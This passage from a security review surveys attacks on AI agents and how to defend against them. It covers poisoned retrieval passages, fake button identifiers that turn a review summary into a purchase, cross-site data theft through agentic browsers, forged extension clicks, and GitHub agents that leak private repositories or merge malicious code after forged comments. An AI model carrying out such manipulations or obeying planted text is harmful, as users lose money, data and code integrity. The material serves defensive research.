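*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question. The passage gives a false answer and claims that sources with the true answer are out of date. Korn reports that the two versions of this attack originally succeeded on 95% and 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

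Korn tested the 95% version on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, using 921 questions and 2.68 million passages. An ordinary search retrieved ten passages, at most one of them planted. Korn kept only questions for which the search normally found a correct passage, and calculated each system's attack success rate using only the questions that system answered correctly without an attack.

An ordinary system, which gives all ten passages to the model at once, produced the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 24.4% for a recursive language model, which uses code to examine a larger body of text in parts. Without an attack, both answered about 92% of questions correctly. The recursive system may have benefited from reading more genuine text, so its lower rate does not necessarily reflect better reasoning about the same evidence.

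Korn also tried a system in which ten agents each read one passage and then debate the answer. Even when nothing was planted, it gave no answer to 41.4% of questions and answered only 56.6% correctly. Korn's implementation differed from the original design, which may explain some of this loss.

To find out why the attack worked, Korn compared it with a plainly written false passage. In three of the four systems tested, most of the attack's advantage came from its wording, not from a better position in the search results. Korn concludes that defenses should focus mainly on how models use the passages they retrieve. Keeping a planted passage out of the context would still stop the attack.

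These rates may not carry over to a workplace. Natural Questions covers facts from Wikipedia, which the model may have learned in training. Its training data is unlikely to include a company's hotel limit, so the model would have less basis for rejecting a false one. Resistance also depends on the model used. Korn cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems based on Claude resisted much better than others.

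Several other groups have tried to make the tests more realistic or demanding:

- *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests one planted document per target on four models and four retrievers, across three sets of questions.
- *InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add a few documents and query the model through its public interface but cannot inspect its internals.
- *Confundo* (2026) takes account of the processing that documents undergo before a search, which can break up planted text and make it harder to retrieve.
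- *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) uses a collection of only 60 policy rules. Its planted rules rank highly for all the query types tested, even though the attacker does not know the questions in advance.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites benchmarks suggesting that success rates measured with a single attacker can be misleading when several compete to influence the same system. This might happen on the public web, where rival sellers could each try to get an assistant to recommend their product.

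Zou et al. and Korn both searched the whole collection for every question. A company's search should exclude documents that the employee isn't allowed to open, but neither experiment measures how much that would reduce the risk.

### Harmful actions and false answers

Suppose a planted note gives a false bank account for a supplier. If an employee asks an agent to pay the supplier, the agent proposes a payment call with that account number, and a mediator can inspect the number before any money moves. If the employee only asks for the account number and then makes the payment at the bank, the money goes to the same wrong account, but the agent has made no payment call for the mediator to check.

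The agent's search may still pass through the mediator but, as with EchoLeak, there is no reason to block it. Zou and colleagues give other examples of harm from answers alone, such as biased product recommendations and a false report that a company faces bankruptcy. Planted text can also make a model refuse to answer, as in the Blocker and MutedRAG attacks listed in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

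Defenses designed around actions can miss these harms. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a check that shows each tool result to a model and treats the content as safe if the model does not respond with another tool call. A passage with a false hotel limit would normally pass, because reading it gives the model no reason to call a tool.

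Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful actions would also pass. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The agent uses the expected tool but sends the money to the attacker. The problem is even harder with a trusted-but-unauthorized value, which comes from a trusted source but isn't something the user asked for.

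Poisoning could also affect the mediator itself. If the mediator looks up its rules in a searchable collection, someone who can add a rule may be able to make it approve a harmful call. The rule collection and the search that selects from it would then have to be tamper-proof too, as a reference monitor must be.

### Defenses at the retrieval stage

#### Access rights

Each passage can carry the access rights of the document it came from, so an employee's search considers only passages the employee may open. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives AC-RAG as an example of such fine-grained authorization. The system should apply the rights before it selects the top k passages. If it retrieves five passages and then removes four that the employee may not read, the model has only one left. The system also has to update the rights on all of a document's passages when somebody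 changes its sharing settings.

Access rights limit how much data an attacker can steal through a manipulated assistant and how many employees a planted document can reach. They do not protect an employee from a document that an attacker has shared with them, because the employee has permission to read it even if its contents are unreliable.

#### Limits on who can add text

Restricting what can be added to the search index addresses poisoning more directly, since each of these attacks needs a way to add text. A company could keep outsiders' items out of the index until an employee accepts them, or index only selected folders, though either would make recent documents from customers and suppliers harder to find.

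Staff could review every change to a collection of 60 policy rules, but they could hardly review every message in a company's mail. Review by coworkers also gives limited protection against trusted insiders, whom Zou and colleagues include among the possible attackers. A company has even less control over public sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

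#### Source labels

A source label can record who owns a document, where it came from and when it last changed. The survey lists D-RAG as a system that applies such provenance controls to the collection. The software should take these details from the document store rather than the text, because an attacker can write anything in the text, including that a passage is the latest version. An on-screen notice of the kind Reddy and Gujral recommend could then show an employee that a hotel limit came from an outsider's file.

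Labels protect less well when the system only adds them to the model's context, because planted text can imitate them there. Ordinary software can enforce a stricter rule, such as answering questions about spending limits only from the finance department's policy folder. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) proposes a related defense based on information-flow control, which restricts how information from one part of a system can affect another.

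Labels can also help staff find the document behind a false answer. *Needle-in-RAG* tries to trace the poisoning to particular characters in the retrieved text. This could help staff remove a planted sentence without deleting the whole document, but the employee may already have acted on the answer.

#### Filtering

Filters try to recognise or remove harmful text before the model uses it. Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing and a perplexity filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and found both insufficient. Much of their planted text was fluent because a language model had written the false statements in it. *Needle-in-RAG* adds that newer attacks can optimise for fluency as well as for retrieval and the desired answer.

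Yu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a more aggressive filter, although they tested agents performing office tasks, not document search. Their system first asks a model what data a tool should return and in what format, then extracts only that data. The system also uses the tool-call check described above, which can remove the text that triggered a call. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in areas such as banking, travel and email.

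The table gives benign task success (the share of tasks completed when there is no attack) and the success rate of the strongest attack tested. The ranges cover both possible orders of the extraction step and the tool-call check.

| Model | Benign task success: no defense | Benign task success: filter | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 44.3–48.5% | 26.5% | 0.3–0.5% |
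| llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% | 27.8–28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0–0.2% |
| qwen3-32b | 83.5% | 37.1–45.4% | 29.8% | 0.0–0.1% |

The filter almost eliminated the attack, but qwen3-32b, the most successful model without a defense, completed about half as many tasks when the filter was on. Yu and colleagues attribute much of this loss to models mistaking ordinary data for a trigger and removing information the task needed.

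Extraction works best when the agent needs a short value with a predictable format, such as a date. Questions about documents often require whole passages, where planted text can more easily go unnoticed. Even for a short value, a format check cannot verify that the value is true. The filter would pass a false hotel limit to the model because it is still a plausible sum of money.

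## Browser agents that click inside a logged-in session

The assistants in the EchoLeak and GeminiJack attacks searched an organization's data and wrote answers. A browser agent can also act on the pages it reads by clicking buttons and filling in forms. It does this in the user's own browser, often while the user is logged in to shops, webmail and other accounts.

When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The website uses this cookie to identify the account, so it treats the agent's clicks as the user's. If a shop already has the user's card and delivery address, one click may be enough to place an order.

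### How the agent chooses what to click

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, code that describes elements such as headings, buttons and links. The full code is long, so many browser agents give the model a summary of the page instead. In the agents that Choi and colleagues examined, software produces this summary by fixed rules:

1. It removes the HTML tags and any content that is invisible on the page.
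2. It assigns an identifier, such as "ref_7", to each remaining button, link or piece of text.
3. It sends the model a list of these elements with their labels and identifiers.
4. It keeps a separate map that links each identifier to the real element on the page. The model does not receive this map.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a kettle's reviews, and the page shows only the first few. The list includes a button labelled "Next Page" with the identifier "ref_7", so the model returns a call to click "ref_7". The agent looks up the identifier in its map and clicks the real button.

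The details vary between products. Nanobrowser, an open-source agent, adds the summary to the model's context at every step without waiting for a tool call. Antigravity, a Google coding tool that can also browse the web, gives the model each element's screen position as well as its number.

The identifier in a click call is an authority-bearing argument, meaning it determines whom or what the call reaches. If a mediator receives only a call to click "ref_7", it can't determine whether the click turns a page or spends money. It also needs the agent's map from identifiers to page elements.

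### A false button in a product review

In Choi and colleagues' main browser example, the attacker can post a product review but can't change anything else on the page. Part of the review imitates a line of the page summary, describing a "Read More" button with the identifier of the shop's real "Buy Now" button. If "Buy Now" is element 3, the model now associates element 3 with "Read More", while the agent's map still links it to "Buy Now".

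| Text on the page | What the model takes it for | What the agent's map contains |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's purchase button | A "Buy Now" button, number 3 | Number 3 is the purchase button |
| The attacker's review | A review and a "Read More" button, number 3 | One piece of text, with its own number |

When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of this review and returns a call to click element 3. The agent looks up that number and clicks "Buy Now". The attacker can predict the number because these agents count elements in the order they appear.

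This is a form of data injection, so the model is still summarising reviews when it causes the purchase. Choi and colleagues compare the attack to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in a visitor's browser. Websites usually prevent that by making sure browsers treat a customer's review as text, not code. This doesn't help here, because the browser does display the review as text and the mistake happens later, in the model.

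The attack worked on Nanobrowser, Antigravity and Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome. On Antigravity, the team could also fake an element's position to make the agent click wherever they chose. The harm depends on what a click can do on the site. In a cloud storage service, for example, an attacker could share a file containing a false identifier and lead the agent to act on one of the victim's private files.

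Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm before it clicked, but it said only that it intended to click an element, not which element or why. A user who had asked for a summary of several pages of reviews would expect such requests and could not tell which one was harmful.

A better message would identify the button as "Buy Now", using the label from the agent's map. A mediator could use the same label to refuse a purchase when the user has asked only for a summary. The mediator would have to ignore the model's explanation, which would refer to a "Read More" button. Choi and colleagues did not test such a mediator on web pages. It would have trouble with vague labels, since a button marked "Continue" may open the next page of a form or complete an order.

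### Success rates and random identifiers

The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives elements random identifiers at runtime. The attacker has to write the review in advance, so they can't know which identifier "Buy Now" will have when the agent reads the page.

Choi and colleagues tested this change on six models. They wrote artificial page summaries in Nanobrowser's format, planted a false button in each, and checked whether the model's answer contained the attacker's data. They then replaced the sequential numbers with random strings. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

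| Model | Sequential numbers | Random, attacker doesn't know the identifier | Random, attacker knows the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

The rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the test used only about 15 attacks. If so, a single attack could account for the difference between 93.3% and 100%, but not for the much larger gap between the best and worst models. The tests covered models from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

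Random identifiers did not reduce accuracy on harmless pages, where it stayed between 97.8% and 100%. Removing brackets and similar characters from page text also made the attack less successful, but it damaged legitimate content, which lowered accuracy on harmless pages to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

The last column shows that the protection depends on keeping the identifier secret. Four of the models were more likely to accept the false button when it carried the correct random string than when it carried a plain number, possibly because a matching string makes the false entry look more authentic. An agent should therefore generate new identifiers each time it reads a page and never put them where the website could read them.

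Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to the developers before submitting their paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The paper does not mention a fix for any of the three vulnerable agents. Their developers could add random identifiers with a small change, but this would protect only the link between an identifier and its element. A page could still contain ordinary instructions to the agent, and a different study found Atlas vulnerable to those.

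### Rules that keep websites apart

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading or changing another's pages. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. If a user has a bank's page and an untrusted site open in separate tabs, code on the untrusted site can't read the account balance, even if that site also displays the bank's page in a frame, a smaller window within its own page.

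The same-origin policy restricts websites but not the person using the browser, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into a form in another. A browser agent has much of the same freedom. An untrusted page still can't read the bank's page, but its text may lead the agent to read the balance and type it into the untrusted page's form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in such cases the policy is only as strong as the agent's defenses against prompt injection.

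Their main example works as follows.

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which displays a page from another site in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads both the page and the frame. Planted text tells it to include the frame in its summary and enter the summary into a form.
4. The form submits itself and sends the private content to the attacker.

Many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside another site's frame, and browsers may withhold the login cookies that the framed page needs to show private information. The attack can also work in reverse, with a malicious advertisement in a frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying because pages with private information often carry advertisements.

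Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products in January and February 2026. They built harmless test pages and asked each agent to read or act on them. To check whether an agent would obey a page, they told it to follow the page's instructions, which is a weaker test than a real injection.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Followed the test page's instructions |
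|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft on Atlas in agent mode, in both directions. Gemini, Claude and Comet could also read the other site's content and type text, but they declined to follow the page's instructions. Those refusals are limited evidence of safety, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write sophisticated injections. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

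The products with the fewest abilities were the hardest to misuse. Firefox sends the model only the text of the outer page, without any frames, in a fixed prompt that the user can read. Copilot did not read frames either, but it read other open tabs without asking for permission.

Claude in Chrome could run JavaScript on a page or inside a frame from another site, which was the most powerful ability in the study. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this to show how an agent could act on one site on behalf of another, although they gave the instruction themselves and did not have a working prompt injection. Claude and Atlas in agent mode could also read passwords that the browser displayed as dots.

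Another risk arises without any planted instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could use information from earlier chats when answering questions about a different site. For example, an agent may correctly warn a user that a banking page is fake, but later give out that page's telephone number as the bank's because the number is still in the chat history. As with the poisoned documents in workplace search, a mediator would have nothing to block because no harmful tool call would occur.

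Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browsers to isolate agents by origin, record where information came from and limit its movement between sites. Trail of Bits, a security company that demonstrated similar attacks on unnamed products, also recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Wang, Chen and colleagues take up the idea in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026).

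A strict version would make many agents much less useful. Someone may want an agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket on a supermarket's site, which requires moving information between origins. The browser would need a way to identify which transfers belong to the task. In ceLLMate, a research system, websites supply rules for what agents may do on them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this works only if the rules are correct and that it burdens web developers.

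### Google's design for agents in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written on behalf of Google's Chrome security team, is the most detailed published plan for making these distinctions. The main Gemini model, called the planner, reads web pages and proposes actions. Parker accepts that reading those pages makes the planner vulnerable to injection, so other components check its proposed actions.

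The first is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that approves or rejects each action according to whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't send it instructions directly from a page. After a rejection, the planner can try a different action, or return control to the user if it fails repeatedly.

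Google also limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function sorts relevant origins into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The agent may read from origins in both sets, but may click and type only on those in the read-writable set. Chrome does not send the model content from any other origin, including content in frames. In the recipe example, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. An unrelated webmail tab would be in neither set.

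The gating function does not read untrusted web content either. Before the agent opens a new site, a version of the critic checks that the site is relevant. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since an invented address could leak private data.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a stored password. The model never receives the password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to" pause for confirmation. While the planner is working, a classifier scans every page for injections and can block actions based on pages it flags.

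This design is well suited to stopping attacks that move data between unrelated sites, but it offers less protection within one site. In Choi and colleagues' example, the review and the "Buy Now" button have the same origin, and the agent needs permission to click on that origin to reach the later reviews, so the origin sets would allow the purchase. Webmail has the same problem because a stranger's message and the user's private correspondence are on the same site.

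The critic might catch the false "Read More" button, depending on what metadata it receives, which Parker does not specify. If Chrome supplies the real element's label, the critic can detect a purchase that the user didn't request. If the critic receives only the planner's description, it will probably approve the click as an attempt to read more reviews. The remaining safeguard would then be the confirmation before a purchase, which depends on Chrome detecting that the click completes an order.

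The limits on sites also depend on correctly identifying which sites are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not made clear how it decides this or how well the decision withstands malicious input. An open-ended request, such as planning a holiday, could justify a long list of sites. Data could then move from any readable site on the list to any writable one.

Google released only part of the design at first. Parker says the first version tracks only the read-writable set. About two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini could read frames from other sites. The partial release may explain this, but their tests could not establish the cause. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of these boundaries. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to test each change but gives no success rates.

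### Developers' published injection rates

Anthropic publishes the most figures for browser agents. In November 2025, it reported a test in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could adapt its approach. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without extra safeguards and 1.4% with the latest ones.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, replaces those figures with results from a harder test. Newer models had reached a rate of zero on an earlier evaluation, so the company retired it and used stronger attacks from professional testers.

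| Model | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Probes | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The probes are trained detectors that scan page content and warn Claude about likely attacks. The action classifier is a mediator that compares a proposed action, such as opening a site or entering text, with the user's request and blocks the action if the two do not match. Anthropic says all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

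The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the attack success rate depends on the attacks used. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the rate was 1.4% in the first test and 16.7% in the second. The model settings and grading method also changed, so stronger attacks may not explain the entire difference. Still, a user who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the risk from better attackers.

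Both sets of figures count only attacks that the model encountered, because Anthropic excludes trials in which the agent never reaches the planted text. This measures the model's resistance more clearly, but it doesn't give the probability that a user will suffer an attack during a task.

The company's separate system card for Opus 5 also reports no successful prompt injections in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

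Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. In a mid-2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave an injection score for connectors but not for browsers, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that outside researchers at the security company LayerX got AI browsers including Atlas and Comet to bypass their guardrails.

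Anthropic's tests also cover prompt injection, which the company defines as malicious instructions hidden in content, so they don't address the false "Read More" button, which contains no instruction. Opus 4.5 accepted a false button in a third of Choi and colleagues' tests. Nobody has published results for that attack on Opus 5 or on Claude in Chrome with its new classifier. The classifier would face the same difficulty as Google's critic, since a click to read more reviews appears to match the user's request unless the classifier knows which button the agent will press.

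### Clicks forged by another extension

An attacker can also misuse a browser agent without planting anything in the pages it reads. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) that let another extension in the same browser start a Claude task by forging the user's click.

The flaw grew out of an earlier one, ClaudeBleed, which LayerX found in April 2026. Claude in Chrome accepted messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. LayerX explains that it checked only which site a message came from, not which script had sent it. Another extension could add a script to claude.ai and use it to give Claude any instruction.

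In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three are practice tasks for new users, and three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. A click on a particular button on claude.ai starts the chosen task. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude in Chrome did not check this mark. An extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore create the button, choose a task and start it with a scripted click.

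Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, writes that any extension a user installs can do this. The Hacker News limits this to extensions that can run a script on claude.ai. Such an extension must also work within the nine tasks, so the attacker can no longer write the prompt.

The damage depended on the user's settings. By default, Claude asked for approval before it read any mail, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user had selected "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6. Manifold also found that Claude's side panel could start in a mode without permission checks if its web address contained a certain setting. Only Claude in Chrome could create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it.

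Manifold reported both problems on May 21, 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic then closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. It closed the second report as informative, on the grounds that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had chosen to run unattended. By June 9, Anthropic had marked its internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved. But Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80 on July 7, and The Hacker News confirmed this by examining the extension. There was no patch as of July 14.

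Anthropic's August announcement does not mention the flaw, but it describes a change that could make the flaw more serious. Claude in Chrome now approves actions automatically if the classifier rates them as safe and consistent with the request, unless the user turns this off. If forged clicks still work, the classifier would check actions against a request the attacker selected, so reading Gmail would be consistent if the attacker had selected a task to read Gmail.

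Better resistance to injection can't fix this, because the model is carrying out a legitimate task that arrived through its normal command channel. In SearchLeak, similarly, a link supplied a query as if the employee had typed it. A mediator has to establish who made a request before it can usefully check an action against it. Manifold's proposed fix does this with one line of code that rejects clicks made by a script.

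Until such a fix is in place, users can require approval for each action and remove extensions that have access to claude.ai. Companies can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites. In September 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

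## API connectors and the GitHub cases

An API connector exchanges structured requests and records directly with a service, so a mediator can read the function name and every argument. This makes a single call easier to check than a browser agent's click, where the mediator must first find out which button an identifier refers to. But several attacks on agents connected to GitHub used calls that would each have passed such a check.

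GitHub hosts the code of software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug, comment on other people's issues, or propose a change to the code in a pull request. The project's maintainers decide which pull requests to merge.

### A private repository copied into a public one

GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent do all of this on a user's behalf. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report by the AI security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on agents that use the server. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

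1. The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus, through the Claude Desktop application, to look at the game's open issues.
2. The agent listed the issues and read the planted one.
3. Following the planted instructions, it read the owner's private repositories.
4. It opened a pull request on the game and included what it had found.

Anyone could read the pull request, which contained details of the private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

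GitHub had no reason to refuse any of these calls. Anyone may read a public issue, and the owner may read their own private repositories and propose changes to their own game. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the server uses the user's account. The agent therefore had all of these permissions. The harm came from the order of the calls. If the agent had opened the pull request before reading the private repositories, it would have had no private data to include.

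Willison's three conditions for data theft usually arise from a user combining several tools. In his commentary on this attack, he notes that GitHub's server met all three by itself.

A mediator that compared each call with the owner's request might have stopped this attack, because looking at issues does not require reading other repositories. The attack would have been harder to stop if the owner had asked the agent to fix the issues, because a fix normally ends in a pull request and the agent may have a good reason to consult the owner's other code. By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

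### Token scope and one repository per session

A connector sends GitHub a token with each request, and the token's scope determines which repositories the connector can reach and what it can do there. A token limited to the game's repository would have prevented the leak, because GitHub would not have returned the private files regardless of what the model had read. A token with read-only access to every repository would have blocked the pull request instead.

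Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. It recommends a rule that a mediator can enforce at runtime, limiting the agent to one repository per session. The mediator records the owner and repository from earlier calls and blocks any call to a different repository. In the demonstration, the agent's first call was to the game's repository, so the mediator would have blocked the first attempt to read a private one.

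| Limit | Reading the private repositories | Opening the public pull request | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for the game only | Refused | Allowed, with nothing private to include | The user needs different tokens for different projects |
| Read-only token for everything | Allowed | Refused | The agent cannot propose changes |
| One repository per session | Refused after the first call | Allowed, with nothing private to include | The agent cannot work across repositories |

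The session rule lets the user move to another project without changing credentials. Invariant Labs, which sells the software that enforces the rule, says the agent keeps its full functionality within authorized boundaries. That is true only for tasks that fit in one repository. The rule would wrongly block a programmer from updating a shared library and the two programs that use it if they are in separate repositories.

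The rule also has gaps. It applies only to the tools on its list, and a search across the whole account may not name a repository. It doesn't cover other connectors either, so an agent that has read one private repository could still send its contents by email.

### Filters based on the author

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem with changes to its server alone. In December 2025, GitHub added a lockdown mode to its MCP server that can reduce the untrusted text reaching the model (GitHub, 2025). In public repositories, this mode withholds issues, comments and pull requests written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code directly), and it would have withheld the planted issue.

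Issues exist largely so that outsiders can report problems, and GitHub's documentation states that a workflow for sorting everyone's issues has to run with lockdown off. Lockdown mode also had a flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when one server handled requests from several people over the web, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. Much like Hardy's compiler, the server did not keep track of whose authority it was using.

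GitHub took the idea further in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter with five levels of trust, from merged code at the top to content from blocked users at the bottom. Software assigns each item's level using GitHub's records of who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. The workflow's author sets the minimum level the agent may read. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the product also stages the agent's writes and vets them before they take effect.

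In July 2026, Noma, which had earlier found GeminiJack, disclosed an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows that closely resembled the 2025 attack. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider could get the agent to publish private code in a comment by posting one issue in a public repository.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. Both explanations can be true, because a workflow that can reach only its own public repository cannot publish private code, even if the model may always be vulnerable to manipulation.

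The default settings do not impose that limit. GitHub's reference page for the filter lists "all" as the default for which repositories an agent may read, although the workflow's token can restrict this. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the system so far tracks the movement of private data without blocking it. Limiting the token's scope is therefore the more dependable protection against these leaks.

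### A forged comment from a maintainer

The leaks in 2025 and 2026 relied on planted instructions. Choi and colleagues instead attacked coding agents with planted data, using the same technique as the false "Read More" button in a product review. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which write code and run commands on a programmer's computer.

In the first attack, a programmer has an error that others have discussed in a GitHub issue. Because strangers can comment there, the programmer tells the agent to apply only the fix the maintainer suggested. The agent retrieves the comments, each with its author's name and role. When a stranger openly suggests a command, the agents generally refuse to run it.

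The attacker posts a comment containing text that imitates the start of another comment, with a maintainer named as its author. GitHub returns one comment under the attacker's real name, but the model treats it as two and runs the command in the fake second comment. In the demonstration, that command installed a malicious package.

The attack worked on all three agents, whether they fetched the comments through GitHub's MCP server or its command-line program. The MCP server removes invisible characters and hidden text by default, but a forged comment can be written in visible text.

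A check on whether the action matches the request would approve the installation, because the programmer asked for the maintainer's fix and the agent describes the package as that fix. By default, all three agents ask for approval before running a command. In the Claude Code test, the only person who could have rejected the package saw an approval screen that repeated the attacker's claim that the maintainer had suggested it.

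A mediator would need to check that a maintainer really wrote the command. It could fetch the comments directly from GitHub and read their author fields with an ordinary parser. The imitation inside the attacker's comment would not change those fields. Lockdown mode should also stop the attack, since it selects comments by GitHub's record of the author.

### A forged code review

In the second attack, a programmer asks an agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looks good. Before deciding, the agent normally makes one call to retrieve the contributor's description and then a second to retrieve the code changes.

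The attacker submits malicious code with a description that imitates the agent's own records. The description includes what looks like a completed second call that returned a harmless change. The model treats the code as already reviewed, approves the harmless version and merges the malicious one. In the Claude Code demonstration, the description showed a small correction to a password field, while the real change added a script to the login page.

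This attack also worked on all three agents. It is harder to prepare than the forged comment, because the attacker must know how the agent marks the start and end of a tool call. Choi and colleagues got the models to reveal these formats with jailbreaks, which they say are not guaranteed to succeed.

The programmer had asked the agent to merge the pull request if the code looked good, so comparing the call with the request would again reveal nothing wrong. The approval screen showed only the merge command and the pull request number. Choi and colleagues observe that a programmer could detect the attack by checking the code personally, but this would defeat the purpose of an automated review.

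The harness, however, logs the calls it executes. A mediator with access to that log could refuse any merge unless the agent had retrieved the code changes for the same pull request. The planted text can mislead the model about earlier calls, but it cannot add an entry to a log kept outside the model. This rule would ensure only that the agent had received the real changes, and the model might still misjudge them.

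Lockdown mode is less useful here than against the forged comment because it returns an error for pull requests from people without push access, which are the ones that most need review.

The same kind of forgery affected other connectors. In separate tests, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender when asked who had written an email. Claude Code attributed a Slack message from an ordinary member to the channel's administrator.

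### How often data injection succeeds

Choi and colleagues first tested models without any tools. They collected records such as emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments in JSON, a format that labels each value with a field name. They planted false data in some records and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. Across six models, the attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. The percentages are consistent with about 67 attacks per model, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

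Planted text that imitated a complete record succeeded at the rates above, but fragments that didn't form a valid record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

Adding a random string to every field name, and telling the model to trust only fields with that string, reduced the rate to between 0% and 3.0%. Unlike with web pages, the rate stayed this low even when the attacker knew the string. Accuracy on harmless records barely changed for four models but fell by about seven percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and five for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text was as effective against the attack. But as on web pages, this damaged legitimate content, and accuracy fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

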